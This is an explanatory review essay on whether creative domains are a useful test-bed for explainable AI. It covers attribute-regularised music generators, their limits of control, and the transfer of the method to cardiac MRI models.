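# Are the arts a useful test-bed for explainable AI in medicine and driving?

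## What is claimed for the arts as a test-bed, and by whom?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make the workings or outputs of AI models understandable to people. Many of its standard examples come from medicine and driving, such as explaining why a model arrived at a particular diagnosis or how the models in a self-driving car work. Both domains are safety-critical, meaning that a system's failure can injure or kill, so they are awkward places to try out a method nobody trusts yet. Some researchers have therefore proposed developing such methods on music, images and other creative work, then applying what they learn to safety-critical domains.

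The proposal goes back to a 2021 workshop paper by Nick Bryan-Kinns, then at Queen Mary University of London, and six co-authors. In the version now online, *Exploring XAI for the Arts*, Bryan-Kinns, Banar and colleagues (2023) argue that the arts need about as much robustness and reliability from AI models as healthcare and the car industry do, with far fewer ethical and life-critical consequences. They write that this makes the arts "a great test-bed for AI innovation". A test-bed here is a setting where people try out a method before using it where it matters more. They then turn from AI in general to explanation, writing that work on explaining creative AI "could" inform the design of explanations for safety-critical systems. No one appears to have tested this hedged claim as a whole.

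Bryan-Kinns (2023), in *Explainable AI for the Arts*, a short paper for a workshop on human-centred XAI, imagines an AI system that needs a reboot in the middle of a concert. This would be a catastrophe for the performers, whatever the size of the audience, but it would put nobody's life in danger. Benford, Hazzard and colleagues (2023), in *Five Provocations for a More Creative TAS* (trustworthy autonomous systems), describe a real failure in a piece for a pianist and a self-playing piano. The system once failed so badly that the performer had to apologise to the audience for giving no performance at all.

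### What counts as an explanation

The word "explanation" has a narrow and a wide meaning in this literature. Many machine-learning researchers use it only for the reasons behind a model's decision, such as why it labelled a photograph "cat". Bryan-Kinns (2024), in *Reflections on Explainable AI for the Arts (XAIxArts)*, prefers the wide meaning, which includes anything that helps people understand a model, such as facts about its training data and how well it performs. The choice matters for the test-bed claim because, under the wide meaning, a display of how much electricity an image generator uses is an explanation, but it would not help a radiologist decide whether a shadow is a tumour.

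There are two main ways to get an explanation in the narrow sense. Researchers can build a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a neural network in which some of the internal controls correspond to things with names. Or they can leave the model as it is and run a second procedure afterwards to work out what drove its output. Both approaches have drawbacks. Hemment, Aylett and colleagues (2019) point out in *Experiential AI* that simpler models may predict less accurately, and that many after-the-fact methods are "local", meaning they pick out patterns in one region of interest and do not describe the whole model.

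A saliency map is a common after-the-fact explanation for images that marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output. For a chest X-ray, a program can calculate how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change the model's score for pneumonia, then colour the pixels with the largest effect. It can also cover the image one patch at a time and record how far the score drops. Both methods give the doctor a heat map laid over the X-ray.

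That heat map can be judged by its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what the model computes, and by whether a person decides better with it than without it. Suppose one hospital treats sicker patients and prints a marker in the corner of its films, and a model has learned to detect that marker and ignore the lungs. A faithful map would highlight the corner, even though a false map highlighting the lungs would look more sensible. But faithfulness doesn't guarantee usefulness, since a complete printout of a network's millions of numbers is perfectly faithful and helps nobody. A plausible but false map can do harm by leading a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis. Accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong is known as over-reliance. Hemment and colleagues are concerned with the kind of failure the printout illustrates when they object that people want to know why a system reached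 one decision and not another, but get an opaque description of machine logic.

### The argument in steps

Bryan-Kinns and colleagues make their case in a few sentences, without setting it out formally. In full it would run something like this:

1. AI systems in the arts have to be about as robust and reliable as those in medicine or driving.
2. When they fail, the cost is much lower.
3. What people learn about explanation in one domain is not tied to that domain.

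Therefore work on explanation in the arts can inform the design of safety-critical systems.

The paper states the first two premises but cites no evidence for the first. It never states the third, which the conclusion needs. Without it, a musician's success with an explainable synthesiser would be evidence only about synthesisers. The first premise also concerns how reliable the models must be, while the conclusion is about explanations. A stage-lighting system may have to be extremely dependable without anyone needing from it the kind of explanation that a cardiologist needs from a diagnostic tool.

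The founding paper comes closest to giving a reason for the third premise when it discusses time. Musicians need feedback they can understand while they are playing, since a late reaction can derail a performance, and the paper notes that medical care and transport also have time-sensitive uses where the same features would help. The resemblance is real for a driver who has two seconds to react, but mostly absent for a pathologist who reads a slide the next morning. This suggests a better version of the premise, in which a finding carries over between particular tasks that share a particular feature, not between "the arts" and "medicine" as wholes.

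It is also unclear what is supposed to carry over. At least four different things could, and they are not equally portable.

The **algorithm** is the easiest part to transfer. Code that colours the influential pixels of a painting will also run on a medical scan, perhaps with some adaptation, but that doesn't show that its explanations are useful in medicine.

**Evidence that the explanation is faithful** is harder to transfer to other fields, because a test on a music model shows only that the explanation matched that model, trained on that music. Anyone relying on the result for a model that reads heart scans has to repeat the test on that model or give a reason to expect the same outcome.

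**Evidence that the explanation helps people decide** is as much about the people and their task as about the software. A composer may be happy with either of two melodies, but a doctor who chooses the wrong one of two diagnoses may harm someone.

The last is **evidence good enough to permit use**, the record that a regulator, hospital or carmaker would want to see before allowing the system to be used with patients or in traffic.

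The founding paper promises only to "inform the design" of safety-critical systems, and for that it may be enough to transfer an algorithm and a few ideas about how to present its results. The word "test-bed" suggests more, because engineers who run an engine on a test-bed expect to learn something from the measurements about the engine in the aircraft. The paper's own contribution is closer to the more modest claim. It is a music generator with a few controls that follow named musical properties. The paper reports measurements of how closely the controls do so, but the system had not yet been studied with musicians.

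### A difficulty in the founding paper

The same paper also gives grounds for an objection. It notes that XAI research has concentrated on functional, task-oriented domains such as financial modelling, and that the resulting techniques are therefore hard to apply directly to creative models. It concludes that XAI for the arts should move away from functional explanations and try to convey the "gist" of what a model is doing. Yet it also predicts that lessons from the arts will be useful in hospitals and cars. It does not explain why lessons would transfer in that direction if the differences between domains make transfer hard in the other.

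Later statements make the contrast sharper. Bryan-Kinns remarks that musicians improvising together do not usually ask each other to justify every note, so detailed explanations may be the wrong goal for creative AI. *Exploring XAI for the Arts* (Bryan-Kinns, 2023), written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in November 2023 as a summary of the founding paper, adds that art typically has no "right answer" and that confusing results may be welcome, though its next paragraph again calls the arts a great test-bed. The proposal for the first XAIxArts workshop, held in June 2023, goes further. In *Explainable AI for the Arts*, Bryan-Kinns, Ford and colleagues (2023) list surprise, confusion and failure as resources for creative practice and acknowledge that these are at odds with the usual aims of XAI. They also ask which parts of a creative process might usefully stay unexplained, a question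 unlikely to arise in the design of a braking system.

A defender could reply that the arts are the harder case, so a method that can cope with open-ended, real-time use will easily handle a narrow task. This is doubtful, since a task can be harder in one respect and more forgiving in another. A better reply is that the gist is sometimes enough in safety-critical work too, as when a driver taking back control from an automated car has no time for details. But a clinician who has to sign off a single diagnosis will want the grounds for it, and there the gist is not enough. The most defensible reading is probably that the underlying techniques transfer between fields, and each field then works out its own style of explanation. The objection is much weaker against that reading, but the claim is then only about algorithms.

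In 2021 the arts also had little work on explainable AI that other fields could use. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues surveyed 87 papers on AI music, most of them taken from an earlier review, and found that 73 described systems that generate music without human collaboration. In 41 there was no real-time interaction. In 76, a person could tell that the system had produced some music but could not reliably tell what it had done with their input. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues took these figures as a reason to start work on explanation in the arts. The figures are equally a reason to expect the arts to draw on other fields for some time before contributing anything in return.

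Arora and Sarkar (2023), in *On the Injunction of XAIxArt*, a paper for the first workshop, question whether explainable AI should be brought into the arts. They argue that explainability in AI ethics is primarily a moral demand, and that it is not obvious whether artists would meet it by explaining the technique, the general character of AI systems, or the artwork itself. This is also a problem for the test-bed idea, because if what is being explained differs between two studies in the arts, it is difficult to say what their results would mean for a medical scanner.

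### From "test-bed" to "lens"

The test-bed claim was strongest in June 2023, when the workshop proposal called the arts an "ideal" rather than a "great" test-bed and dropped "ethical" from the list of things less at risk there. The November summary returned to the 2021 wording. Bryan-Kinns was an author each time, and none of the restatements added new evidence, so the repetition should not count for much as support.

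After that the phrase no longer appears. In January 2024, looking back on the first workshop, Bryan-Kinns called the arts a "counterpoint" to functional explanations of AI. The contributions described there point to more contrast than resemblance between the arts and functional settings. Jamal Knight and colleagues, for example, wanted explanations that would help them re-create glitches in motion tracking, whereas an engineer would want to remove them. Other participants needed explanations during a live performance, and some creative work with AI stretches over years. In more functional settings, someone typically uses an explanation once, to understand a decision or find a gap in the training data.

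*Explainable AI for the Arts 2 (XAIxArts2)*, the proposal by Bryan-Kinns, Ford and colleagues for the second workshop in June 2024, describes the arts as an "alternative lens" for examining XAI. Participants at that workshop drafted a manifesto. *XAIxArts Manifesto* (Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of the arts as a lens and applies it to what it calls "technocentric" explanation, meaning explanation that is mechanistic or oriented to productivity. It calls for artists' residencies in AI laboratories, hackathons, open datasets, and projects that use glitches to reveal how a model works. It mentions healthcare as an area where others have explored XAI, but does not propose trying out methods in the arts for use in healthcare.

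Later works take the same position. For the third workshop, in June 2025, *Explainable AI for the Arts 3 (XAIxArts3)*, by Ford, Wilson and colleagues, offered an "alternative perspective" and turned the earlier conclusion into a question, asking whether insights from the arts could apply to XAI more broadly. The abstract of a chapter by Bryan-Kinns, Perry and colleagues (2025), published that October in the handbook *Human-Centered AI in Arts*, contrasts safety-critical situations with the arts, which it presents as an alternative lens. The first three workshops drew 85 participants and 35 accepted submissions. For the fourth, in July 2026, *Explainable AI for the Arts 4 (XAIxArts4)*, by the organisers Zheng, Broad and colleagues, offers a "distinctive lens" and makes no test-bed claim. Where it discusses exchange between fields, it describes the arts as the recipient, with openings for creative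 XAI to borrow from alignment research and from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

Neither the manifesto nor the 2026 proposal retracts the earlier claim or explains why it is missing. A change of audience cannot fully explain the omission, because the "ideal test-bed" line appeared in a proposal to the same conference that hosted the later workshops.

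The change of metaphor matters because a test-bed has to resemble the place where the method will end up, whereas the arts are useful as a lens because they differ from that place. Looking through the lens produces a question or a design idea that somebody still has to try out in a clinic or a car. The paper by Benford and colleagues, two of whom helped to organise the first workshop, shows how this can work. They contrast the caution and control that people want in transport and healthcare with the improvisation and surrender of control that artists look for, and ask whether other systems might borrow from art. One of them had watched a self-parking car park in a very tight space so slowly that a queue built up behind it, which was a technical success but a social failure. This is a good observation about self-parking cars, but it provides no evidence about how to explain one.

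A separate programme, "experiential AI", began at the University of Edinburgh, predates the test-bed claim and gives the arts a different role. In 2019, Hemment and colleagues proposed that art can mediate between computer code and human comprehension. They pointed to artists such as Mario Klingemann, whose pictures reveal distortions in how algorithms interpret the world, and launched a call for artists in residence with Ars Electronica in Linz and the Edinburgh International Festival. *Experiential AI* (Hemment, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach that combines arts and engineering to make AI tangible to non-experts and so give responsible deployment a firmer basis. In *Public XAI, Creative AI for Good, and other emerging themes*, The New Real, a research group that grew out of the programme, names explainable AI for the public as one of its directions.

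The two groups overlap, and Drew Hemment co-organised the 2024 and 2025 XAIxArts workshops, but their claims differ. In experiential AI, the artwork is itself the explanation. An installation about a diagnostic model may misrepresent the model or teach visitors nothing about it. Researchers could check for both by comparing the installation with the model and questioning visitors, without having to assume that anything learned from music holds in medicine.

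## How does an explainable music generator work?

The system that accompanied the original test-bed claim writes variations on one bar of melody. A user gives it a bar, drags two dots around a screen to ask for more notes or a wider range, and hears the result. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues built it by combining MeasureVAE, a published neural network that generates single bars of music, with a published training method that ties a few of the network's internal numbers to musical properties. They say the novelty is limited, but later researchers have tested its method thoroughly enough to find where it fails.

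### From a bar of music to 256 numbers

MeasureVAE is a variational autoencoder, a model made of two neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the input from that code alone. Each position in the list is a latent dimension, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't specify what any of the numbers represent.

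The inputs were bars from 20,000 Irish folk melodies, all single lines without chords. The researchers wrote each bar as 24 symbols, six to a beat. Each symbol is a note name, a sign that the last note continues, or a rest. The encoder turns those 24 symbols into 256 numbers.

The "variational" part deals with gaps in the latent space. A plain autoencoder can scatter its codes anywhere, so a point between two melodies may decode to nonsense. A variational autoencoder encodes each bar as a small region instead of a point, and an extra training term pulls the regions towards a standard bell curve around zero. Neighbouring codes then tend to decode to similar music. A user can make a new bar by encoding an old one, changing some numbers in its code and decoding the result.

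A musician cannot tell which of the 256 dimensions to change. A property such as the number of notes can be spread over many of them, and changing any one makes hardly any audible difference.

### Tying a number to a property

Attribute regularisation is a way of training the network so that a chosen dimension follows a chosen property. Pati and Lerch (2019), in *Latent Space Regularization for Explicit Control of Musical Attributes*, introduced the version used here. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues applied it to the first four of their 256 dimensions, one for each of these properties:

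- rhythmic complexity, roughly how syncopated the bar is
- note range, the distance from the lowest pitch to the highest
- note density, the number of notes in the bar
- average interval jump, the average distance in pitch between one note and the next

They picked these because music researchers often use them, and call the selection "somewhat arbitrary".

The aim is simple. If one bar has more notes than another, its number on the note-density dimension should be higher. During training, the program takes a small batch of bars and looks at every pair. It subtracts one bar's attribute value from the other's to get a difference Da, and does the same with their codes on the chosen dimension to get Dr. The loss, meaning the error that training tries to reduce, is then

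L = average of | tanh(δ × Dr) − sgn(Da) |

The sign function, sgn, turns any positive number into 1 and any negative number into −1. The function tanh smoothly maps any number into the range between −1 and 1, and this smoothness lets the training procedure calculate which way to adjust the codes. The researchers choose the value of the multiplier δ.

For example, suppose one bar has 4 notes and a code of 0.2 on the note-density dimension, and another has 8 notes and a code of 0.5. The attribute difference is 4 − 8 = −4, so its sign is −1.

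| Case | Latent difference | After tanh | Target | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes 0.2 and 0.5, no multiplier | −0.3 | −0.29 | −1 | 0.71 |
| Codes swapped, no multiplier | 0.3 | 0.29 | −1 | 1.29 |
| Codes 0.2 and 0.5, multiplier of 10 | −3 | −0.995 | −1 | 0.005 |

The wrong order produces nearly twice the error of the right one. Without a multiplier, even the right order leaves a large error, because the codes are close together. Training could reduce it to 0.005 only by pushing the codes 3 units apart, against the pull of the bell curve, which keeps most codes within about two units of zero. With a multiplier of 10, a gap of 0.3 is enough. *Attribute-based Regularization of Latent Spaces for Variational Auto-Encoders* (Pati and Lerch, 2020) uses this multiplier for music. The founding paper gives the older 2019 formula, which has no multiplier and squares the errors, so the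 penalty would be 0.50 for the right order and 1.67 for the wrong one.

Only the order of the attribute values matters, so the target for a bar of 8 notes is the same whether the other bar has 4 notes or 7. The trained dimension therefore resembles a knob with "fewer" at one end, "more" at the other and no numbers in between. The method needs only the attribute values, however they were obtained, whereas an earlier method from 2017 worked only with properties that had a suitably smooth formula. In their 2020 paper, Pati and Lerch applied the new loss to melodies and to the thickness and slant of handwritten digits. Other researchers later used it on heart scans.

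### What the scores measure

The interpretability score measures how well a single latent dimension predicts a property, and the best score is 1. Pati and Lerch's version fits a straight line between the two. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues report scores of 0.80 for rhythmic complexity, 0.99 for note range, 0.99 for note density and 0.91 for average interval jump. Without attribute regularisation, all four scores were 0.0002 or lower.

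Regularisation barely reduced the network's accuracy. On melodies held back from training, the network rebuilt 99.68% of the music correctly with regularisation and 99.77% without it. If those are percentages of symbols, the network got about one symbol wrong every 13 bars with regularisation and one every 18 bars without it.

Rhythmic complexity probably scores lowest because it overlaps with note density. Pati and Lerch (2020) got 0.83 for it on a similar collection of tunes and found a correlation of about 0.89 between the two properties. Bars with many notes tend to be syncopated, so the model is trained to separate two properties that mostly rise and fall together.

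The near-zero scores without the method are less impressive than they look, since nothing in ordinary training would make one particular dimension follow note density. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison for their demonstration, in which users of the unregularised model would get four controls that follow the directions in which its codes vary most. Both versions would then produce audible changes, so the comparison would test whether the musical labels help.

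### The interface

The online demonstration has two square pads. One controls rhythmic complexity and note range, and the other controls note density and average interval jump. A white dot marks the position of the original bar, and the user drags a red dot to request a different one. The original stays on screen next to the new version, in piano-roll notation, a grid of pitch against time.

Coloured maps of each pad show how much of each property the decoder produces at every position. Another map shows how many training melodies lie at each position, so the user can see where the output is likely to be unusual for an Irish tune. In the version without regularisation, the property maps are a single colour because moving the dot has no real effect on the music. A picture of the latent space can therefore explain the generator only if training has given the space some structure.

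The system responds immediately because the team generated the audio in advance. They took ten positions on each of the four dimensions, decoded all 10,000 combinations and stored the results. The other 252 numbers keep their values from the original bar. The encoder and decoder remain unexplained. The system handles one bar at a time and offers no control over timbre or longer structure.

Bryan-Kinns and colleagues judged how explainable the generator is using the three scales from their survey of AI music papers. These measure the AI's role (from lone generator to colleague), how interactive it is, and how much common ground it allows, meaning how far a person can tell what it did and why. Most of the surveyed systems scored low for role and common ground. Even Shimon, a marimba-playing robot that improvises with people, reached only the middle level of common ground, because it doesn't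 explain its choice of notes to its fellow players. Hyperscore, a composition program that shows its response to a user's melodic curve, did better.

The designers rate their own system near the top for common ground and describe it as acting "somewhat like a colleague". They concede that it "needs in-depth study and validation by users", including to establish whether the pads pair the right properties.

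### Why a readable dimension may not control the music

A score of 0.99 for note density means that someone who sees a bar's code can tell quite accurately how many notes it has. A musician wants the reverse, which is to change the code and get the notes. Pati and Lerch (2021), in *Is Disentanglement Enough?*, found that the first does not guarantee the second. ("Disentanglement" is the field's word for keeping different properties in separate dimensions.)

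Pati and Lerch trained three kinds of autoencoder, including their own, on artificial two-bar melodies with nine exactly known properties, such as scale, rhythm and the direction of each arpeggio. All three separated the properties about equally well. They then took 1,024 melodies, moved one dimension at a time through six positions and recorded which properties of the output changed. Their own method gave the least independent control. In one example, moving the dimension for scale did not change the scale.

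They also decoded 10,000 points from the latent space and checked whether the results had valid properties, such as belonging to one of the scales in the dataset. On average, 24% of the results were valid with their method, compared with 45% and 54% with the other two. Pati and Lerch call the empty regions "holes".

This happens because the two halves of the network learn differently. The attribute loss acts on the encoder, which learns to place busy bars at one end of the dimension and sparse bars at the other. The decoder learns by rebuilding real bars from the encoder's codes. When a user raises one number and leaves the other 255 unchanged, the decoder may receive a combination that did not occur in training. The other dimensions may also still carry information about the number of notes, which the decoder can use instead.

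This was a hard test for the method, which Pati and Lerch had designed for quantities such as note density. A scale is a category, so the scales had to be numbered to fit the method. But that can't fully explain the method's weaker result, because one of the rival methods was also designed for quantities and did much better. The founding paper offers some evidence of control, because the values on its coloured maps come from decoded music and rise in the right direction. But the maps cover only the bar in the demonstration, and the reader has to judge them by eye.

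In *Conditional Diffusion as Latent Constraints for Controllable Symbolic Music Generation*, Pettenò, Mezza and Bernardini (2025) of the Politecnico di Milano trained several systems on about 10 million four-bar melodies and compared the attribute values they requested with those in the output. With Pati and Lerch's method, the correlation between the two was 51% for rhythmic complexity, 37% for contour (how much the melody moves up or down), 10% for note density and 0.4% for pitch range. With their own method, the correlations were between 81% and 99%. Their method leaves the music generator unchanged and adds a small diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a code with the requested property.

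Pettenò and colleagues point out that the older loss fixes only the order of the codes, so nobody knows in advance which code will produce, for example, eight notes. This is a fair criticism, but a musician who adjusts a dot by ear doesn't need to know. It also seems too weak to explain a correlation of 0.4%. If the pitch range rose steadily with the code, even along an unknown curve, the correlation should normally be clearly positive. Over much of its range, the control probably had little effect on the decoder's output.

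A second paper by the same team supports this reading. *On the Joint Minimization of Regularization Loss Functions* (Pettenò, Mezza and Bernardini, 2025) used the same method and settings on the same kind of melodies, and reported a rank correlation of 0.998 between code and pitch range. That test encoded and decoded 22,000 existing melodies without changing the control. Although the two papers measure correlation differently, the nearly perfect agreement in this test almost disappears when someone changes the control.

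The second paper is mainly about how strongly to weight the attribute loss. With a weight of 1, the method ordered the codes almost perfectly, but they no longer followed the bell curve, and the overlap between the two distributions fell to 60–79%. With a weight of 0.001, the overlap was 86–99%, but the rank correlations dropped to 0.53–0.66. Users of the strong weighting therefore have to find where the real codes lie before choosing new ones. The founding team did this by setting the limits of their pads from the codes of the training melodies. Pettenò and colleagues instead reshape the attribute values into a rough bell curve before training. This kept the rank correlations above 0.99 and the overlap at 88% or more, though again on melodies that the model had only encoded and decoded.

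The gap between reading and control is probably the most useful finding from this line of work for the test-bed claim. Only a direct check of the output revealed it, because the usual scores looked excellent.

### From Irish tunes to other music

Results also vary with the kind of music and the model's design. *Exploring Variational Auto-Encoder Architectures, Configurations, and Datasets for Generative Music Explainable AI* (Bryan-Kinns, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares MeasureVAE with AdversarialVAE, which feeds the desired properties straight to the decoder and trains the encoder to remove them from the code. On the Irish tunes, with 256 dimensions, MeasureVAE rebuilt 99.7% of held-back symbols and AdversarialVAE rebuilt 95.3%. But MeasureVAE's properties were harder to change separately. Raising the note density also tended to raise the rhythmic complexity, with a correlation of 0.34,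 compared with 0.18 for AdversarialVAE.

They then trained MeasureVAE on four collections of music, with latent spaces of 4 to 256 dimensions and either two or four regularised properties. Accuracy stopped improving at about 32 dimensions, and they recommend 32 or 64. This is not very surprising, because a bar has only 24 symbols. The model did best on a collection made up mostly of pop and rock, and worst on Turkish makam, a tradition with complex tonal features that the four properties may not capture. The makam collection was also the smallest, so the experiment doesn't show whether its size or its tonal complexity caused the poor result. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues interpret the results as a bias towards simpler styles at the expense of more marginalised ones.

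With four regularised properties, the interpretability score was above 0.95 in 69 of 112 combinations. With two, the score for rhythmic complexity on the Irish tunes never exceeded 0.832. Some scores fell sharply at one size of latent space for no obvious reason, and the musical character of a collection did not predict how well its properties would score. The researchers cannot yet say whether their scores are good or bad. Even within music, results from one genre did not reliably predict results in another, so anyone who applies the method outside music will have to measure interpretability again.

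### In musicians' hands

In *A Tool for Generating Controllable Variations of Musical Themes Using Variational Autoencoders*, Banar, Bryan-Kinns and Colton turned the system into a plugin for standard music software, and a few musicians have described working with it.

*An Autoethnographic Exploration of XAI in Algorithmic Composition* (Noel-Hirst and Bryan-Kinns, 2023) is one composer's first-person account. Noel-Hirst fed the model melodies built on Euclidean rhythms, which spread a given number of notes as evenly as possible over a bar. The Irish training data did not represent these rhythms. The output reflected the training tunes more than the input, so the composer learned more about the dataset than about the model. Noel-Hirst also used the encoder's four labelled numbers in a way the designers had not planned, to gauge how dense or complex a melody was and adjust the rhythm generator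 accordingly. This use relies only on reading the numbers rather than setting them, and the method works best in that direction.

*Using Incongruous Genres to Explore Music Making with AI Generated Content* (Bryan-Kinns, Noel-Hirst and Ford, 2024) describes how three musicians used the plugin for music far from Irish folk. One made glitch music with it over six months, and two members of a punk band used it in four sessions. The band found the first results too "jaunty" and turned rhythmic complexity and note range down almost to zero, which produced a fast phrase on a single note that they thought very punk. They concluded that the rhythmic complexity control was not much use to them. They were also reluctant to give the model their best ideas, and their drummer said the section with AI-generated phrases sounded "wrong".

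The band clearly learned to steer the model, at least roughly. But two of the three musicians were co-authors of the paper, and neither study compared labelled controls with unlabelled ones or tested whether users could predict what moving a control would do. The validation called for in the founding 2021 paper would need both the comparison and the test.

Some later work uses no labels. *Embodied Exploration of Latent Spaces and Explainable AI* (Wilson, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-hour performance in Berlin in which performers explored a voice model through movement sensors in their clothing. In *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency*, Zheng, Xambó Sedó and Bryan-Kinns (2026) note that the latent dimensions of audio models lack easily understood musical attributes. Their toolkit maps such a latent space onto a flat surface, which musicians can explore with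 a stylus to learn what each region sounds like.

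## Has a method gone from the arts into medicine or driving?

At least one method has gone into medicine. Attribute regularisation, the training method behind the melody generator, reached heart imaging three years after Pati and Lerch introduced it for folk tunes, and its route is easy to trace through citations.

### From Bach chorales to heart scans

The idea of tying one latent dimension to one musical property slightly predates the 2019 paper. In *GLSR-VAE*, Hadjeres, Nielsen and Pachet (2017) trained a variational autoencoder on the soprano lines of Bach chorales and tied one of its 12 latent dimensions to the number of notes. Moving along that dimension added notes to a melody, and the network's reconstruction accuracy dropped by only about 1%. Their method needs a property that changes smoothly, but a note count takes only whole numbers, so they regularised the average count implied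 by the decoder's probabilities.

Pati and Lerch removed the difficulty in 2019 by comparing only the order of the values, and tried the new loss on two properties of folk tunes. In their 2020 paper, they added Bach chorales, simple geometric shapes and 70,000 handwritten digits. They wanted more than one kind of data because most researchers in the field had developed and tested their methods only on images.

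*Attri-VAE* (Cetin, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the heart. It used the formula from the 2020 paper unchanged, with the same multiplier of 10 that Pati and Lerch had chosen for music.

### What Attri-VAE does

Cetin and colleagues wanted a model that could tell healthy hearts from those damaged by a heart attack and show which features of the heart were involved. They had 100 labelled scans from the public EMIDEC collection, 67 of damaged hearts and 33 of healthy ones. They trained the model on 70 scans and kept 30 for testing.

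Each scan is a three-dimensional picture of the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood around the body. The encoder turns it into 64 numbers. The decoder and a small extra network both take these numbers as input, and the extra network predicts whether the heart is healthy. Training penalises its wrong diagnoses as well as the errors penalised in the melody generator. The team also produced heat maps showing which parts of a scan most affect a given number.

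One version of the model replaced note density and pitch range with the patient's age, gender and tobacco use, and four measurements of the heart: the volume of the ventricle, the volume of its muscular wall, the thickness of that wall, and the ejection fraction, which is the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. A second version used seven "radiomics" features, which software calculates from the scan, such as how round the ventricle is or how varied the texture of its wall looks.

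The interpretability scores were high. In the first version they ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, except for tobacco use at 0.70, and the radiomics features averaged 0.91. Without attribute regularisation or the diagnostic network, the first version's seven scores averaged only 0.11. Regularisation alone raised the average to 0.86, and adding the diagnostic network raised it to 0.90, so nearly all of the improvement came from regularisation, the borrowed part. This comparison is fairer than the one in the founding paper on music, because Cetin and colleagues scored the unregularised model on dimensions that were already informative about each attribute. However, the test covered only 30 people.

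Diagnosis worked well on the original dataset but poorly on 40 scans from ACDC, another public collection. Half of those scans were of healthy hearts.

| Method | Accuracy on EMIDEC | Accuracy on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Attri-VAE with radiomics features | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Attri-VAE with heart measurements and patient facts | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Plain variational autoencoder with a diagnostic network | 0.87 | 0.53 |
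| Radiomics features with a conventional classifier | 0.77 | 0.60 |

An accuracy of 0.97 means 29 correct diagnoses out of 30. On the outside data, the same model got 23 out of 40 right, and tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in five. The conventional classifier, which was much worse on the original data, got one more outside scan right than the best version of Attri-VAE.

The outside test was hard because the two collections contain different types of MRI. The EMIDEC scans use a contrast agent that makes scar tissue stand out, while the ACDC scans are films of the beating heart. Cetin and colleagues mention this difference but say they still need to find the main reason for the drop. The ACDC scans do contain enough information for the task, since other teams have sorted them into several diseases with an accuracy of 0.96, though with models built for those scans.

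This result is about diagnosis rather than explanation, but it still matters for the test-bed claim. If a model's performance on one type of heart scan is a poor guide to its performance on another, its performance on folk tunes can hardly replace a test on heart scans.

### What had to change, and what failed

The biggest adjustment was to the weight of the attribute loss. Pati and Lerch used a weight of 1 for music and found 5 to 10 best for handwritten digits. Cetin and colleagues needed at least 100 to get good scores without losing too much detail, and settled on 200. They think this is because heart scans are more complex.

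Input size may be another reason. One of these scans has 512,000 points, while an image of a digit has 784 and a bar of melody has 24 symbols. If the program adds up the rebuilding errors over all the points, a larger input produces a larger total, and the attribute loss needs more weight to have any influence. Whatever the cause, the weight used for music was no guide to the weight needed for the scans, although Pati and Lerch had written in 2019 that their method needed no tuning of this kind.

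The controls for age, gender and tobacco use failed. When the team changed those numbers, the decoded scan didn't visibly change, although the scores for age and gender were 0.93 and 0.98. Raising the number for ventricle volume did make the chamber visibly larger.

Pati and Lerch had found this gap between reading and control in artificial melodies and published the result in 2021. Cetin and colleagues cite Pati and Lerch's earlier paper but apparently not this one. They offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that the method handles yes-or-no properties poorly, as Pati and Lerch had warned in 2020, which could explain the result for gender but not for age. The second is that hearts change shape with age, so a model that holds every other property fixed has almost nothing left to alter when it changes age. This is plausible, but it means that the age control cannot show a doctor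 what the model associates with an older heart, which is the main reason to have that control.

It also undermines one use that Cetin and colleagues propose, which is generating virtual groups of patients to reduce the need to collect real data for clinical trials. If researchers used the age control to make such a group older, the scans would look the same as before.

Even for the controls that seem to work, the evidence is visual. The team saw the ventricle grow in the generated scans but did not measure its volume in a large number of them, as Pettenò and colleagues later did with the properties of generated melodies. Cetin and colleagues acknowledge that human experts still need to evaluate how interpretable the model is. So far there are good scores for reading the codes and some convincing pictures, but no evidence that a cardiologist would understand a case better with the model than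 without it.

### The 2024 successor

Variational autoencoders tend to produce blurred images, which is a problem when details matter. In 2024, Di Folco, Bercea and colleagues tried to fix this in *Interpretable Representation Learning of Cardiac MRI via Attribute Regularization* by training the two halves of the network against each other. The encoder learns to tell real scans from generated ones, and the decoder learns to produce scans that the encoder can't tell from real ones.

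They had far more data than Cetin and colleagues, with scans of 5,360 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, all of whom had reported no cardiovascular disease. From each person's scans they took one slice showing the heart at its fullest and one at its most contracted, and they regularised six volumes.

The new images were much sharper. On a measure of visual difference designed to match human perception, where lower is better, the score for hearts at their fullest fell from 0.37 with Attri-VAE to 0.17. The average interpretability score was slightly lower, at 0.85 compared with 0.88. Regularisation also made less difference than in the earlier study, because the unregularised versions of the two models already scored 0.48 and 0.60. A network can probably learn volume without help more easily than most properties, because volume changes so much of the picture.

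The study also had a problem that Pati and Lerch had found with folk tunes. Ideally, one dimension predicts a property much better than any other. Regularisation reduced this lead from 0.30 to 0.09 in the older model and from 0.40 to 0.06 in the new one. Di Folco and colleagues explain that the volumes are correlated, so several of the regularised dimensions can predict the same volume. Pati and Lerch had warned in 2020 that strongly correlated properties would lead to poor control. That warning would have been more useful to anyone planning the heart study than the scores or settings from the music work.

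Di Folco and colleagues say that their model has many settings and is difficult to train. They have not yet used it to diagnose disease or extended it to properties other than size and shape. Cetin and colleagues mention another team that used attribute regularisation on ultrasound films of the heart to keep the outlines consistent over time.

### Did medicine need the music?

Cetin and colleagues say that Pati and Lerch's method has shown promising results, but they mention only its results on handwritten digits, not those on music. Digits are as low-stakes a test as folk tunes, but they are a standard image benchmark rather than art. The evidence that seems to have persuaded the medical team therefore did not depend on Pati and Lerch's tests on melodies.

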